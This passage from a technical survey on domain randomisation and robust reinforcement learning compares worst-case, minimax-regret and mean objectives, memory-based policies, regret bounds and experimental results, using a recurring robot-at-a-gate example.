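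They also prove that the worst-case value rises with every update. The proof assumes that the worst environment's return stays similar between updates, so it does not cover the case where progress in one environment makes another the worst. It also does not cover the version with a tuned $\kappa$.

The next table shows their results after training. Each entry gives the mean over all sampled environments, then, after the slash, the mean over the worst 10%. The second method is their implementation of EPOpt with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

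| Task | Uniform randomisation | Worst 10% only | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2,305 / 1,705 | 1,213 / 1,069 | 2,065 / 1,878 |
| Hopping | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 | 2,257 / 2,048 |
| Running | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 | 2,537 / 2,167 |
| Pendulum | 907 / 239 | 843 / 332 | 929 / 351 |
| Double pendulum | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 | 9,185 / 5,137 |
| Pole on a cart | 996 / 962 | 895 / 791 | 999 / 988 |

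MRPO had the best worst-case figure in five of the six tasks, though its mean was 10% lower in walking and 15% lower in running. Training only on the worst 10% produced a lower worst-10% figure than uniform randomisation in three tasks. Cautious policies can't explain this, because the method is designed to maximise that figure. The optimiser must have failed to find good policies, perhaps because each update used only about 10 episodes. Some of the evidence against worst-case training therefore reflects poor optimisation rather than the objective itself.

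### Solving the worst case one environment at a time

Work on robust MDPs usually gives the adversary more power than a choice of weights. The engineer specifies a set of possible kernels, and the adversary may pick the worst next-state distribution separately for every state and action. Researchers call such a set rectangular. Rectangularity makes dynamic programming possible again, because each state-action pair has its own worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) presents one algorithm of this type, which evaluates an action by the lowest value that any allowed distribution for that state and action gives.

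A rectangular set can contain environments that nobody considers possible. Suppose a robot must cross two corridors, exactly one of which is wet. It gets through a dry corridor with probability 0.9 and a wet one with probability 0.5, so it succeeds with probability 0.45 whichever one is wet. The smallest rectangular set containing both cases also contains a building with two wet corridors, where the robot succeeds with probability 0.25. A robot that maximises its worst case over this set would choose a detour worth 0.4, even though crossing the corridors is better in both of the cases that can occur.

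Zouitine and colleagues start from two facts about rectangular sets. First, if the policy is memoryless, an adversary who can change the kernel at every step cannot lower the policy's value further than one who must fix the kernel for the whole episode. Second, it doesn't matter whether the policy or the kernel is chosen first, so the best worst-case value equals the lowest of the environments' optimal values. One can therefore search for hard environments and solve each as an ordinary MDP.

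Their method, IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), keeps a growing list of environments and stores the optimal action values for each. In every state, it scores each action by its lowest stored value and picks the action with the highest score. It then searches the whole set of environments for the one where the resulting policy does worst. If the policy's value there matches the score, the search stops. Otherwise, the method solves that environment and adds it to the list.

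At the priced gate, the method could start with A and learn to always try. The search then finds B, where this policy earns −1. In B, trying once and then continuing optimally is worth 0.17 and leaving is worth 0.3, so these are the lowest scores for the two actions. The robot therefore leaves, its value of 0.3 matches the score, and the search ends with the right answer.

The score can be too optimistic, because each stored value assumes that the robot will later act as if it knew the environment. Suppose a robot can go home for 0.4 or enter a hall with two doors, one of which hides a reward of 1. The rewarded door differs between two environments. Entering is worth 1 in each environment if the robot knows the right door, so entering scores 1 and the robot goes in. It then has to pick a door without that knowledge, so its worst-case value is 0. The search returns an environment that is already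 on the list, and the method makes no further progress. A rectangular set also contains an environment where the hall has no reward. The search can add that environment, and the robot then goes home. Zouitine and colleagues say that the method always converges, but not necessarily to the robust value, and that it may stop too soon if the search returns a known environment.

The tests of IWOCS with neural networks covered 11 combinations of simulated robots and uncertain parameters, none of which satisfied the rectangularity assumption. Scores are scaled so that ordinary non-robust training gets 0 and M2TD3, which alternates gradient steps between policy and adversary, gets 1. IWOCS had an average worst-case score of 1.88, compared with 0.70 for domain randomisation. The IWOCS average depends heavily on two hopping tasks with scores of 6.34 and 4.64; without them it is 1.08. On a task where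 a humanoid has to stand up, the search returned the same environment twice in four of ten runs, and the worst-case score stayed at the default policy's level.

### Regret and rare environments

Minimax regret has a different advantage, which is that it focuses training on environments where the policy could do much better, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for cheese. A mouse that learns to run to the corner still navigates well in new mazes but heads for the wrong place, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

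They prove a result about each objective, for returns between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes that separate the two goals, $\beta$ their share in deployment, and $C$ a loss that a corner-seeking policy can exceed in every such maze. If training only guarantees a mean return within $\eta$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\eta$, some corner-seeking policy meets that standard but has a regret above $\beta C$ in deployment. The earlier regret bound has a factor of $1/w_k$ for the same reason. By contrast, a policy whose maximum regret is within $\eta$ of the smallest possible has a regret of at most $\eta$ under any distribution over the same mazes. This assumes the mouse sees the whole maze, so that zero regret is possible everywhere. The robot can't see the hinge, so the bound on its regret at the priced gate would be $0.189+\eta$.

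In the experiments, an adversary stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained the mouse on them. In the corner task, domain randomisation learned the right goal only when about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the wrong one, while 1% was enough for all the regret-based methods. The strongest of these methods also edited stored mazes and used the best possible return in each. It succeeded at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

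Measuring regret takes a lot of computation because it requires the best value in every environment. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes computing optimal action values for a range of parameters as demanding for large problems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate regret as the highest return seen in a maze minus the current average. If the mouse has never done well in a difficult maze, its estimated regret there is small and the adversary does not choose that maze. This happened in a task with keys and chests, where the editing method with estimated regrets did worse than domain randomisation.

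That failure shows a bias towards easy environments, which can affect any method that learns the randomisation distribution during training. The bias is strongest when the method adjusts the weights to increase the return. Raising $w_i$ changes the mean at a rate of $V_i(\pi)$, so the weight shifts to the environments where the policy already does best. At the priced gate, the weights would end at 100% easy hinges and the robot would never give up. MRPO limits this by penalising distance from the worst environment, but among environments at the same distance, its rule still favours those with higher returns.

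Even with exact regrets, minimax regret can fail to distinguish a better policy from a worse one. If regret in one environment can't fall below 0.189, two policies that both reach 0.189 there rank equally, even if one has a regret of 0.18 in every other environment and the other has zero. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) warns that learning can stop once the policy reaches this minimum, because the adversary keeps supplying environments where no improvement is possible.

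### Fitting the distribution to real data

Real data can be used to set the weights without favoring easy or hard environments. Rajeswaran and colleagues alternate between training and short runs on the target robot. After each run, they multiply the weight of every sampled parameter vector by the probability of the observed transitions under that vector. In a test where the target lay far from the initial distribution, five runs were enough for steady hopping and 11 for a good policy, while ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. However, the target was a simulator from the same family, and each run used a partly trained policy, which could damage a real robot.

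Offline domain randomisation avoids new runs by using data that already exist. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, fit a normal distribution $p_\phi$ over simulator parameters $\xi$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to logged transitions $(s,a,s')$ from the real system:

$$\hat\phi=\arg\max_\phi\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'|s,a)\big]$$

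The policy then trains on environments drawn from this distribution, one per episode.

They prove that as the log grows, $\hat\mu$ approaches the true parameters $\xi^*$ and $\hat\Sigma$ approaches zero, in probability. They first show that the expected log-likelihood is highest when the fitted kernel equals the real one. They then show that the average log-likelihood over the log approaches this expectation uniformly over all candidate distributions, so the distribution that maximizes the average ends up near the one that maximizes the expectation. If the log-likelihood also changes at a bounded rate as $\phi$ varies, the convergence holds almost surely.

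The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The real system belongs to the simulator family, and transition densities are bounded and vary continuously with the parameters.
- The mean and covariance lie in a known, bounded range.
- Every logged transition has at least some fixed positive probability under every candidate distribution. The candidates include single simulators, so if the log contains one opened gate, no simulator in the range may have a gate that is rusted shut. Fickinger and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for convergence in probability.
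- Only the distribution concentrated at $\xi^*$ reproduces the real kernel on the logged states and actions.

The last assumption fails at the gate. Suppose $\xi$ is the probability that a try succeeds and the real gate has $\xi^*=0.5$. The expectation in the likelihood is inside the logarithm of each single transition, so the method fits an averaged kernel, as if $\xi$ were redrawn at every step. A distribution concentrated at 0.5 and an even split between 0.1 and 0.9 both give every try a success probability of 0.5, so they have the same likelihood for any amount of data. The spread of a normal distribution also has no effect on the likelihood, as long as the distribution stays between 0 and 1. If the fit returns the even split, the best memoryless policy tries with probability 0.533 and earns 0.409 at the real gate, where always trying earns 0.6. More data would not reduce this regret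 of 0.191. A likelihood for whole episodes, with one draw of $\xi$ for each, would distinguish the two distributions. The assumption is more plausible for a robot whose next position depends on friction plus noise of known size, because uncertainty about friction would then widen the distribution of predicted positions.

Poor coverage has a similar effect. If the robot in the logs always walked round the fence, the data contain nothing about the hinge. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, with no limit on the size of that set.

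These theorems concern the fitted distribution, but a bound on the policy's regret follows from them. Suppose the distribution puts a share $m$ of its probability within distance $\rho$ of $\xi^*$, every policy's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and an episode is worth between 0 and $H$. The best policy for $\xi^*$ then has an average regret of at most $2L\rho m+(1-m)H$. Putting this in place of $C$ in the earlier bound for continuous parameters, which is $C/m+2L\rho$ in this notation, gives

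$$\text{regret at }\xi^*\ \le\ 4L\rho+\frac{1-m}{m}\,H$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, $m$ tends to 1 for any fixed $\rho$, so the regret vanishes. With $H=100$, the second term is 1.01 at $m=0.99$ but 100 at $m=0.5$, which is too large to be useful. The theorem gives no rate, so an engineer can't use it to work out how much data would bring $m$ to 0.99.

### The price of caution

Zouitine and colleagues describe robust policies as very conservative by design, especially when the set of environments is large and rectangular. At the priced gate, worst-case training earns 0.242 less in A and 0.133 more in B than training on the mean. Worst-case training can also fail to distinguish between policies. If the mixture includes an environment where every policy earns 0, any robot that tries with a probability of up to 0.75 attains the best possible worst case, because its values in A and B are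 never negative. Minimax regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret in that environment.

Defenders of the worst case say the problem is the set of environments. They propose using data to shrink it, or dropping rectangularity so that the set no longer contains two wet corridors. They also point to applications where good average performance is not enough. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of an aircraft controller that must work for a range of masses and weather conditions.

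*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) argues against using the mean with an example in which one policy earns a steady 75 in every environment, while five others earn 80 on average between them. Whatever the weights, at least one of the five has a higher mean than the steady policy. These figures fit a case where each of the five earns 100 in four environments and nothing in the fifth, and minimax regret would then select the steady policy. That result depends on choosing a single policy, though. Drawing one of the five at random for each episode earns an average of 80 in every environment and lowers the maximum regret from 25 to 20, but it earns nothing in a fifth of all episodes.

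Supporters of the mean can reply that a failure has little effect on average performance if it really is rare. With 3% stiff hinges, the robot that always tries has a regret of 1.3 at each stiff hinge, but its average regret per gate is only 0.039, compared with 0.189 for the minimax-regret policy and 0.464 for the worst-case policy. Supporters can also give a known rare environment more weight than its frequency would give it. In the maze experiments, raising the share of telling mazes to 10% was enough for domain randomisation to work, but the engineer has to know which mazes to add.

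The reply works for someone who owns a thousand gates and can add up the gains and losses across them. It is weaker for someone with a single gate, for whom 3% is only a guess. It fails if a stiff hinge can break the robot's arm and the reward function leaves out the cost of the repair.

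## Policies that work out which environment they are in

A memoryless robot at the priced gate must follow one rule for both hinges, so under every objective in the previous section, doing better at one hinge means doing worse at the other. A robot that remembers its failures can start with the rule that suits the easy hinge and switch if those failures suggest the hinge is stiff. In a mixture of environments, every transition is evidence about which environment the episode is in, so the best policy generally uses the episode's history.

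### One failed try

At the priced gate, each try costs 0.2, opening the gate earns 1 and leaving earns 0.3. Let $p$ be the probability that the next try succeeds, given everything the robot has seen. One more try, followed by leaving if it fails, is worth

$$-0.2+p+0.3(1-p)=0.1+0.7p$$

This exceeds 0.3 when $p$ is above 2/7, which requires the probability of A, the easy hinge, to be above 0.232. With equal weights, this probability starts at 0.5, so the robot tries. One failure lowers it to 0.1, and further failures would lower it more, so no later try is worthwhile and the best policy is to try once and then leave. As calculated earlier, this policy averages 0.45 (0.73 in A and 0.17 in B), compared with 0.354 for the best memoryless policy and 0.539 for a robot that knows in advance which hinge it faces.

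The remaining shortfall of 0.089 arises because the robot has to find out which environment it is in. In B, it loses 0.13 by making a try that it would skip if it knew the environment. In A, the first try fails one time in ten and the robot wrongly gives up, which lowers its average result there by 0.048.

Memory helps most with rare environments. The next table repeats the weights used earlier for the memoryless robot.

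| Weight of B | Most tries before leaving | Regret in A, with memory | Regret in A, memoryless | Regret in B, with memory | Regret in B, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.048 | 0.236 | 0.13 | 0.133 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.247 | 0.724 |
| 3% | 3 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.352 | 1.3 |

When stiff hinges are rare, the robot needs more failures to infer that a hinge is stiff, but it still stops trying after three, whereas the memoryless robot never stops.

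A clock can replace memory in this example, but not in general. Suppose the robot first passes a cupboard with the same kind of hinge as the gate. It can test the cupboard door once without penalty, and the door swings shut again, so nothing at the gate shows whether it opened. A robot that remembers the result tries the gate up to twice if the cupboard opened and leaves at once if it didn't, which averages 0.50. A robot with only a clock still averages 0.45. The test would therefore be worth a penalty of up to 0.05, although a robot that already knew the hinge type would skip the test if it carried any penalty.

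Kwon and colleagues explain that the robot needs only the current state and the probabilities of the $M$ environments to choose its best next action, so it doesn't have to store the whole history. The value of any fixed plan is linear in those probabilities. If $b$ is the probability of A, leaving is worth 0.3, one try is worth $0.17+0.56b$, and up to two tries are worth $0.053+0.72b$. The best value at each $b$ is the highest of these lines. Point-based value iteration, a standard planning method, computes such lines on a grid of probabilities. For grid spacing $\epsilon$, Kwon and colleagues give a running time proportional to $\epsilon^{-O(M)}$, which grows exponentially with the number of environments.

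In a mixture of $M$ environments with non-negative rewards, the best memoryless policy that may use the time step earns at least $1/M$ of what the best history-dependent policy earns. If environment $i$ has probability $w_i$ and optimal return $V_i^*$, the policy that is optimal for it earns at least $w_iV_i^*$ in the mixture. No policy can earn more than the sum of these $M$ terms, and the largest term is at least $1/M$ of that sum. The factor $1/M$ can't be improved. For example, a robot sees a sign with a number drawn uniformly from 1 to $M$, then enters a hall where it can go through only one of $M$ numbered doors. The reward is behind the door with the number on the sign. A robot that remembers the number always gets the reward, while one that forgets it succeeds in one of $M$ episodes on average.

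### How regret grows with the length of an episode

If a robot quickly identifies its environment and then acts optimally, its total loss should hardly depend on the length of the episode. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ with the highest average value among all history-dependent policies. Their setting has $M$ equally likely environments, including the deployment environment, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ undiscounted steps.

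The theorems also depend on the diameter $D$ and the separation $\delta$. The diameter limits how long it takes to recover from a mistake. In every environment, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most $D$ steps on average. The separation measures how distinct the environments are. Any two environments must have at least one state and action where the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities sum to at least $\delta$, which is a total variation (TV) distance of at least $\delta/2$.

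With separation, the regret of $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ in the deployment environment is at most of order

$$\frac{D\,M^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}$$

so for fixed environments it grows only as the cube of $\log H$. Without any separation it is at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

and the loss per step still tends to zero as episodes get longer. A third theorem gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ for every history-dependent policy on some set of $M$ environments, when $M$ is at least 100 and $H$ is at least $DM$. Apart from logarithms, the upper and lower bounds without separation grow with $H$ at the same rate, but they differ by a factor of $M\sqrt D$.

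These results describe growth rates and are far too loose to predict the loss of a particular robot. With 10 environments, a diameter of 10 and a constant of 1, the bound without separation falls below $H$, the largest possible loss, only for episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps, which is more than nine hours at 50 steps per second. The bound with separation is hardly better for short episodes. For two environments with two states, $D=10$ and $\delta=1.6$, it is 12,400 for an episode of 10,000 steps, but only 38,000 for an episode of a million steps.

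### Comparing the best policy with a simpler one

Nobody knows how $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ behaves, so in their proofs Chen and colleagues construct a simpler policy with a regret of at most $C$ in every environment. They then apply the $C/w_k$ argument from the section on deployment, which here multiplies $C$ by $M$.

When the environments are separated, the simpler policy keeps a list of candidate environments and compares them two at a time. For each pair, it samples the state and action where their kernels differ most, then removes the candidate that explains the samples less well. The route to that state depends on the environment, which the robot doesn't yet know, so it tries each environment's route in turn for $2D$ steps. The route for the true environment succeeds at least half the time, so each sample takes at most about $4MD$ steps on average. After $M-1$ comparisons one candidate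 is left, and the robot follows the best policy for it. A wrong identification can reduce the total reward by up to $H$, but the robot takes enough samples to keep the probability of this error near $1/H$.

The factor $\delta^4$ comes from Chen and colleagues' analysis of the comparison, and they say that their dependence on $\delta$ may not be tight. A simpler test is to count how often the robot lands in the set of next states that are more likely under the first kernel than under the second. The two kernels' probabilities for this set differ by at least $\delta/2$, so by Hoeffding's inequality $8\log(1/\eta)/\delta^2$ samples keep the chance of a wrong decision below $\eta$. For $\delta=1.6$ and $\eta=0.0001$, this is 29 samples. Using this test would replace $\delta^4$ by $\delta^2$ in the theorem and remove the squared logarithm.

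Without separation, two candidates may be too similar to distinguish, so the second construction acts on the most optimistic candidate, the one whose best policy has the highest predicted average reward, instead of trying to identify the environment. If the robot earns the predicted reward, it loses nothing, even if the candidate is wrong. If the observed transitions differ from the candidate's predictions by more than chance would allow, the robot drops that candidate and takes the next. The robot loses at most about $D\sqrt{2n\log(2HM)}$ in reward on a candidate it follows for $n$ steps, and the losses over $M$ candidates add up to a total of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$.

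### Why a larger difference can mean a smaller loss

The bounds for a fixed policy grow with the distance between the environments' kernels. For a policy with memory, a larger distance also makes the environments easier to tell apart, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

Suppose a robot carries 10,000 boxes, one per round, and earns a reward of 1 for each box it gets past a fence. It starts each round from the same place, whether or not the last one succeeded. Walking around the fence succeeds half the time. Pushing succeeds with probability $0.5+\Delta$ in one environment and $0.5-\Delta$ in the other, and the two environments are equally likely. Every memoryless policy gets $5{,}000\,\Delta$ fewer boxes past the fence on average than a robot that knows which environment it is in, because it loses an average of $\Delta$ boxes each time it walks in the first environment or pushes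 in the second.

A robot with memory can push until it has failed $k$ more times than it has succeeded, then walk from then on. In the second environment, it pushes for $k/(2\Delta)$ rounds on average and loses $\Delta$ in each, so the average loss is $k/2$ for any $\Delta$. In the first environment, the robot wrongly switches to walking with probability at most $\big(\tfrac{0.5-\Delta}{0.5+\Delta}\big)^k$ and then loses at most $10{,}000\,\Delta$. The table uses the best $k$ in each row except the last, where the robot can ignore the evidence.

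| Chances that a push succeeds | Average loss without memory | Average loss with memory, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 250 | 7.9 |
| 0.51 or 0.49 | 50 | 19.2 |
| 0.501 or 0.499 | 5 | 5 |

With memory, the guaranteed loss is largest in the third row, where $\Delta=0.01=1/\sqrt H$. Those environments take thousands of rounds to tell apart but still differ enough for the wrong choice to matter. Chen and colleagues' lower bound uses the same idea, with one action slightly better than the rest by an amount that shrinks as episodes get longer. Because that amount shrinks, the bound doesn't contradict their theorem for separated environments, where $\delta$ stays fixed.

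Narrowing the range of environments can reduce the worst loss of a memoryless policy, but for a policy with memory, narrowing the range from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.51 and 0.49 would raise the guaranteed loss from 1.3 to 19.2 boxes.

### Traps and rare environments

Memory doesn't help if the evidence arrives after a choice the robot can't undo. Chen and colleagues show this with $M$ one-way doors, a larger version of the two locking doors described earlier. In environment $i$, only door $i$ leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. The robot finds out whether it chose the right door only after going through it, when it can't go back. Choosing at random loses a share $1-1/M$ of the reward, which is 90% with ten doors, and no policy does better in every environment.

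A bounded diameter rules out such cases, but a robot can do well without one. Leaving the priced gate is irreversible, but memory raised the average return from 0.354 to 0.45 because the robot could gather evidence before it left. How well the robot can do depends on whether it can take an informative action before the irreversible one, and on how much return it gives up by doing so.

Chen and colleagues' other negative result concerns a large set of environments in which the deployment environment resembles no other. One action always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A second action gives less than 0.25 in every environment except one, where it gives 1. With 100 steps and 405 equally weighted environments, trying the second action once loses about 0.25 in reward on average, while the chance of finding the exceptional environment adds at most $50/405=0.12$. The best policy for the mixture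 therefore never tries the second action and loses 50 in the exceptional environment, even though one try would have identified it.

For infinitely many environments, the theorem therefore relies on the earlier smoothness assumption, with its constant $L$, and requires a positive probability $\nu_\varepsilon$ of drawing an environment within distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one. The regret is then at most of order

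$$\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\,\log\big(H\,\mathcal N\big)}}{\nu_\varepsilon}+L\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the number of environments needed to approximate all the others to within $1/H$. The eluder dimension $d_e$ is roughly the length of the longest series of observations in which each one still gives new information about which environment is the true one. If every environment is a weighted combination of $d$ known models, $d_e$ and $\log\mathcal N$ both grow roughly in proportion to $d$. The gap in the proof described earlier also affects this theorem, so the theorem needs the added assumption that the best achievable value varies smoothly, and its last term should be $2L\varepsilon$.

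### The cost of learning such a policy

All these theorems assume that training has found the best history-dependent policy. Finding it is PSPACE-hard even when every kernel is known. Kwon and colleagues construct mixtures in which a learner that doesn't know the kernels needs at least on the order of $(SA/M)^M/\epsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. With 100 state-action pairs, $(SA/M)^M$ is 3.2 million for 5 environments and 10 billion for 10.

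The construction resembles a combination lock. One sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward of 1, and only in one of the environments. Any other sequence earns nothing and looks the same in every environment, so the learner can only try sequences one by one. The transitions in each environment are deterministic, so the difficulty doesn't come from noise in the dynamics.

The exponential data requirement disappears if the learner is told after each episode which environment it was in. Kwon and colleagues' algorithm then has a total regret of order $HS\sqrt{MAN}$ after $N$ steps, which grows only with the square root of $M$, as long as it has a good planner. A simulator can supply these labels without extra work because the engineer set the parameters. The exponential requirement is therefore a risk mainly when learning from unlabelled records, such as the logs of a thousand real gates whose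 hinges nobody inspected.

Kwon and colleagues get the same rate without labels if the transition kernels or rewards of any two environments differ by at least $\delta$ at *every* state and action, the episodes are long enough, and the learner starts from a fairly accurate model. In their tests with 7 environments, 15 states and 3 actions, a poor starting model led to a poor policy. Their proposed method for obtaining the starting model used a million short episodes on a smaller problem with 3 environments and 7 states, and it failed when $\delta$ was below 0.2.

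### Hidden uncertainty from too few training environments

In the examples so far, the robot couldn't see which environment it was in. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the same problem arises when the robot can see everything but has trained on too few cases. A robot trained on only 20 floors can't be sure how slippery a new one is, even if its camera shows exactly what the floor looks like.

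Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the point with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. If it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better, even though that was the worse choice in every training zoo. The cupboard test with a fee is similar. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment.

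They formalise this as an "epistemic POMDP". In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that more data would remove. They start from a prior over the rules that could govern all cases, seen and unseen, and update it on the training cases. Each episode draws one complete set of rules from this posterior and keeps it until the end, which gives a mixture of environments weighted by posterior probability. If the real rules come from the assumed prior, a policy's expected return in this mixture equals its expected return in deployment. Nobody knows the right prior for a neural network and camera images, so the equality is more useful for explaining the problem than for predicting a return.

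Ghosh and colleagues then turned image classification into a task with repeated guesses. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, with a reward of -1 for each wrong guess. They trained it with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values. On new images, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess forever. Suppose the evidence gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A policy with memory guesses the likelier label and then the other, for an average of 0.2 wrong guesses. The best memoryless policy guesses in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, here 2/3 and 1/3, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. A policy that always guesses the likelier label never finds the right one for a fifth of such pictures. On the training images, where the right label is certain, all three policies do equally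 well, so the difference doesn't show up in training returns.

The LEEP algorithm produces a randomised policy without memory. It trains four policies on different resamples of the training levels, penalises each for departing from a combination of all four, and deploys the combination. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP had higher returns on new levels than PPO in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO ended up worse on new levels than its untrained starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. These results support hedging against uncertainty, but they don't measure what memory would add. The levels also differ in layout and appearance as well as in dynamics.

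### Inferring the dynamics during an episode

Programs for simulated robots usually train a network to turn recent transitions into a short vector, and train the policy with this vector as an extra input. They rarely compute exact probabilities over environments.

*Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes an early variant. The method trains many policies in many environments and learns one vector for each policy and one for each environment. It also learns to predict the return of any policy in any environment from the two vectors. In a new environment, it runs an existing policy for the first few steps, infers the environment's vector from them, and uses the policy with the highest predicted return for the rest of the episode. It makes this choice only once, so later evidence can't correct it. It also doesn't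 choose the first steps to be informative, so they may reveal nothing about the dynamics that differ.

More recent programs update the vector throughout the episode. Many train it to encode physical parameters such as mass and friction. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, object that a heavier load and higher friction can have the same effect on motion and call for the same response, so the policy doesn't need to distinguish them. Similarly, at the priced gate, the robot's best choice depends only on whether the next try has a better than 2/7 chance of success, not on why the gate is stiff.

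Xu and colleagues train an encoder that turns a window of recent states and actions into a vector. They train the vector to be useful for predicting the next state, and they use contrastive learning to pull together the vectors of windows recorded under the same parameters and push the others apart. Training therefore needs labels from the simulator showing which windows share parameters, but not the parameter values. They report higher returns on simulated robots than methods that encode parameters, including when the dynamics change during an episode. A short window suits that case because data from before the change soon drops out of it.

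Their theory is less convincing as an explanation. Their bound on the regret in a new environment rises with a constant $L_E$, the largest ratio of the distance between two environments' average vectors to the TV between the windows those environments produce. Since TV is at most 1, $L_E$ is never smaller than the largest distance between two average vectors. Lowering $L_E$ therefore forces the environments' vectors together, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the encoder gives every environment the same vector, which gives the policy no information about its environment. Xu and colleagues recognise this danger and rely on the part of the training that pushes vectors apart to prevent it. But the bound, much like those for memoryless policies, treats any change in the policy's behaviour as a possible source of loss, so it can't account for the benefit of adapting.

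### When the deployment environment is not in the training set

A policy that updates probabilities over its training environments can't identify an environment that had no weight in training. At a gate that opens half the time, a robot trained on the easy and stiff hinges becomes 90% sure after a single failure that the hinge is stiff. It then leaves, and its return averages 0.45, whereas always trying would average 0.6. The memoryless policy that does best in training averages 0.409 at this gate, so memory still helps here.

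Inferring the environment can lower performance when a clue means something different in deployment than it did in training. Suppose the robot learned to test the cupboard before trying the gate, but in deployment the cupboard's hinge is easy and the gate's is stiff. The robot met both kinds of hinge in training, but never in this combination. The test usually succeeds, so the robot tries the gate up to twice. Its average return is 0.078, compared with 0.17 for a robot that ignores the cupboard, tries the gate once and leaves.

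One precaution is to check for unfamiliar dynamics before deployment. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) train several critics, networks that estimate the value of each action, to be accurate on data from familiar simulators. They also penalise the critics for fitting data from a more widely randomised simulator. They then measure how much the critics disagree on a small set of records from the target system. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, they widen the randomisation, train further and check again. They tested the method on simulated robots and a four-legged robot.

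Danesh and colleagues support the check with a proposition that any change in the physical parameters outside the training range must change the true action values by at least a proportional amount. This is false, because a parameter can change while every action value stays the same, as when a gate swings left instead of right and both landing spots are equally good. The Lipschitz conditions they assume limit how fast values can change but don't guarantee that they change at all. The evidence for the check is therefore experimental. The check also needs records from the target system, and because it runs before deployment, it can't detect a change in a robot's surroundings halfway through an episode.

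## What experiments show when the dynamics change

The bounds limit how much performance a policy could lose in the worst case. Researchers have to measure how much trained policies actually lose, ideally by changing the dynamics by a known amount and keeping everything else fixed.

### Adding noise to the kernels

Jin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their federated algorithms. They drew a central kernel $P_0$ and five other kernels $P_1,\dots,P_5$, then trained on the five blends

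$$P_k^{\kappa}=\kappa P_k+(1-\kappa)P_0$$

At a noise level $\kappa$ of 0, the five training environments are identical. At 0.8, a fifth of each environment's transition kernel comes from $P_0$. Some of the environments were randomly generated MDPs with a discount factor of 0.9. The others were versions of a "windy cliff", a 4-by-4 grid where the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 100 for falling off a cliff. Wind of strength $\theta$, between 0 and 1, pushes the agent down with probability $\theta/3$.

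The table gives mean scores across 16,000 runs for QAvg, which solves the averaged kernel, and two versions of PAvg, which averages policies. ProjPAvg is the version described earlier, and SoftPAvg replaces the projection with a softmax.

| Noise level | Random MDPs: QAvg | SoftPAvg | ProjPAvg | Windy cliff: QAvg | SoftPAvg | ProjPAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.42 | 35.15 | 34.97 | 133.97 | 133.97 | 119.97 |
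| 0.2 | 35.23 | 34.97 | 34.92 | 133.97 | 133.97 | 118.47 |
| 0.4 | 34.80 | 34.58 | 34.54 | 133.97 | 133.96 | 115.82 |
| 0.6 | 34.14 | 34.02 | 34.02 | 133.96 | 133.95 | 111.46 |
| 0.8 | 33.29 | 33.25 | 33.38 | 133.65 | 133.59 | 103.53 |

All these scores were measured in the central environment $P_0$, not in the five training environments. Jin and colleagues used it as a stand-in because computing the best policy for the mixture is intractable. They read the results as agreeing with their theorems, but the theorems concern the averaged kernel and the mixture, while the test uses $P_0$, which is absent from the training set whenever $\kappa>0$. At $\kappa=0$, QAvg finds the best policy for $P_0$, so its drop in score from the top row is an average deployment regret. At $\kappa=0.8$, this regret is 2.13 on the random MDPs (6% of the best score) and 0.32 on the windy cliff (0.2%).

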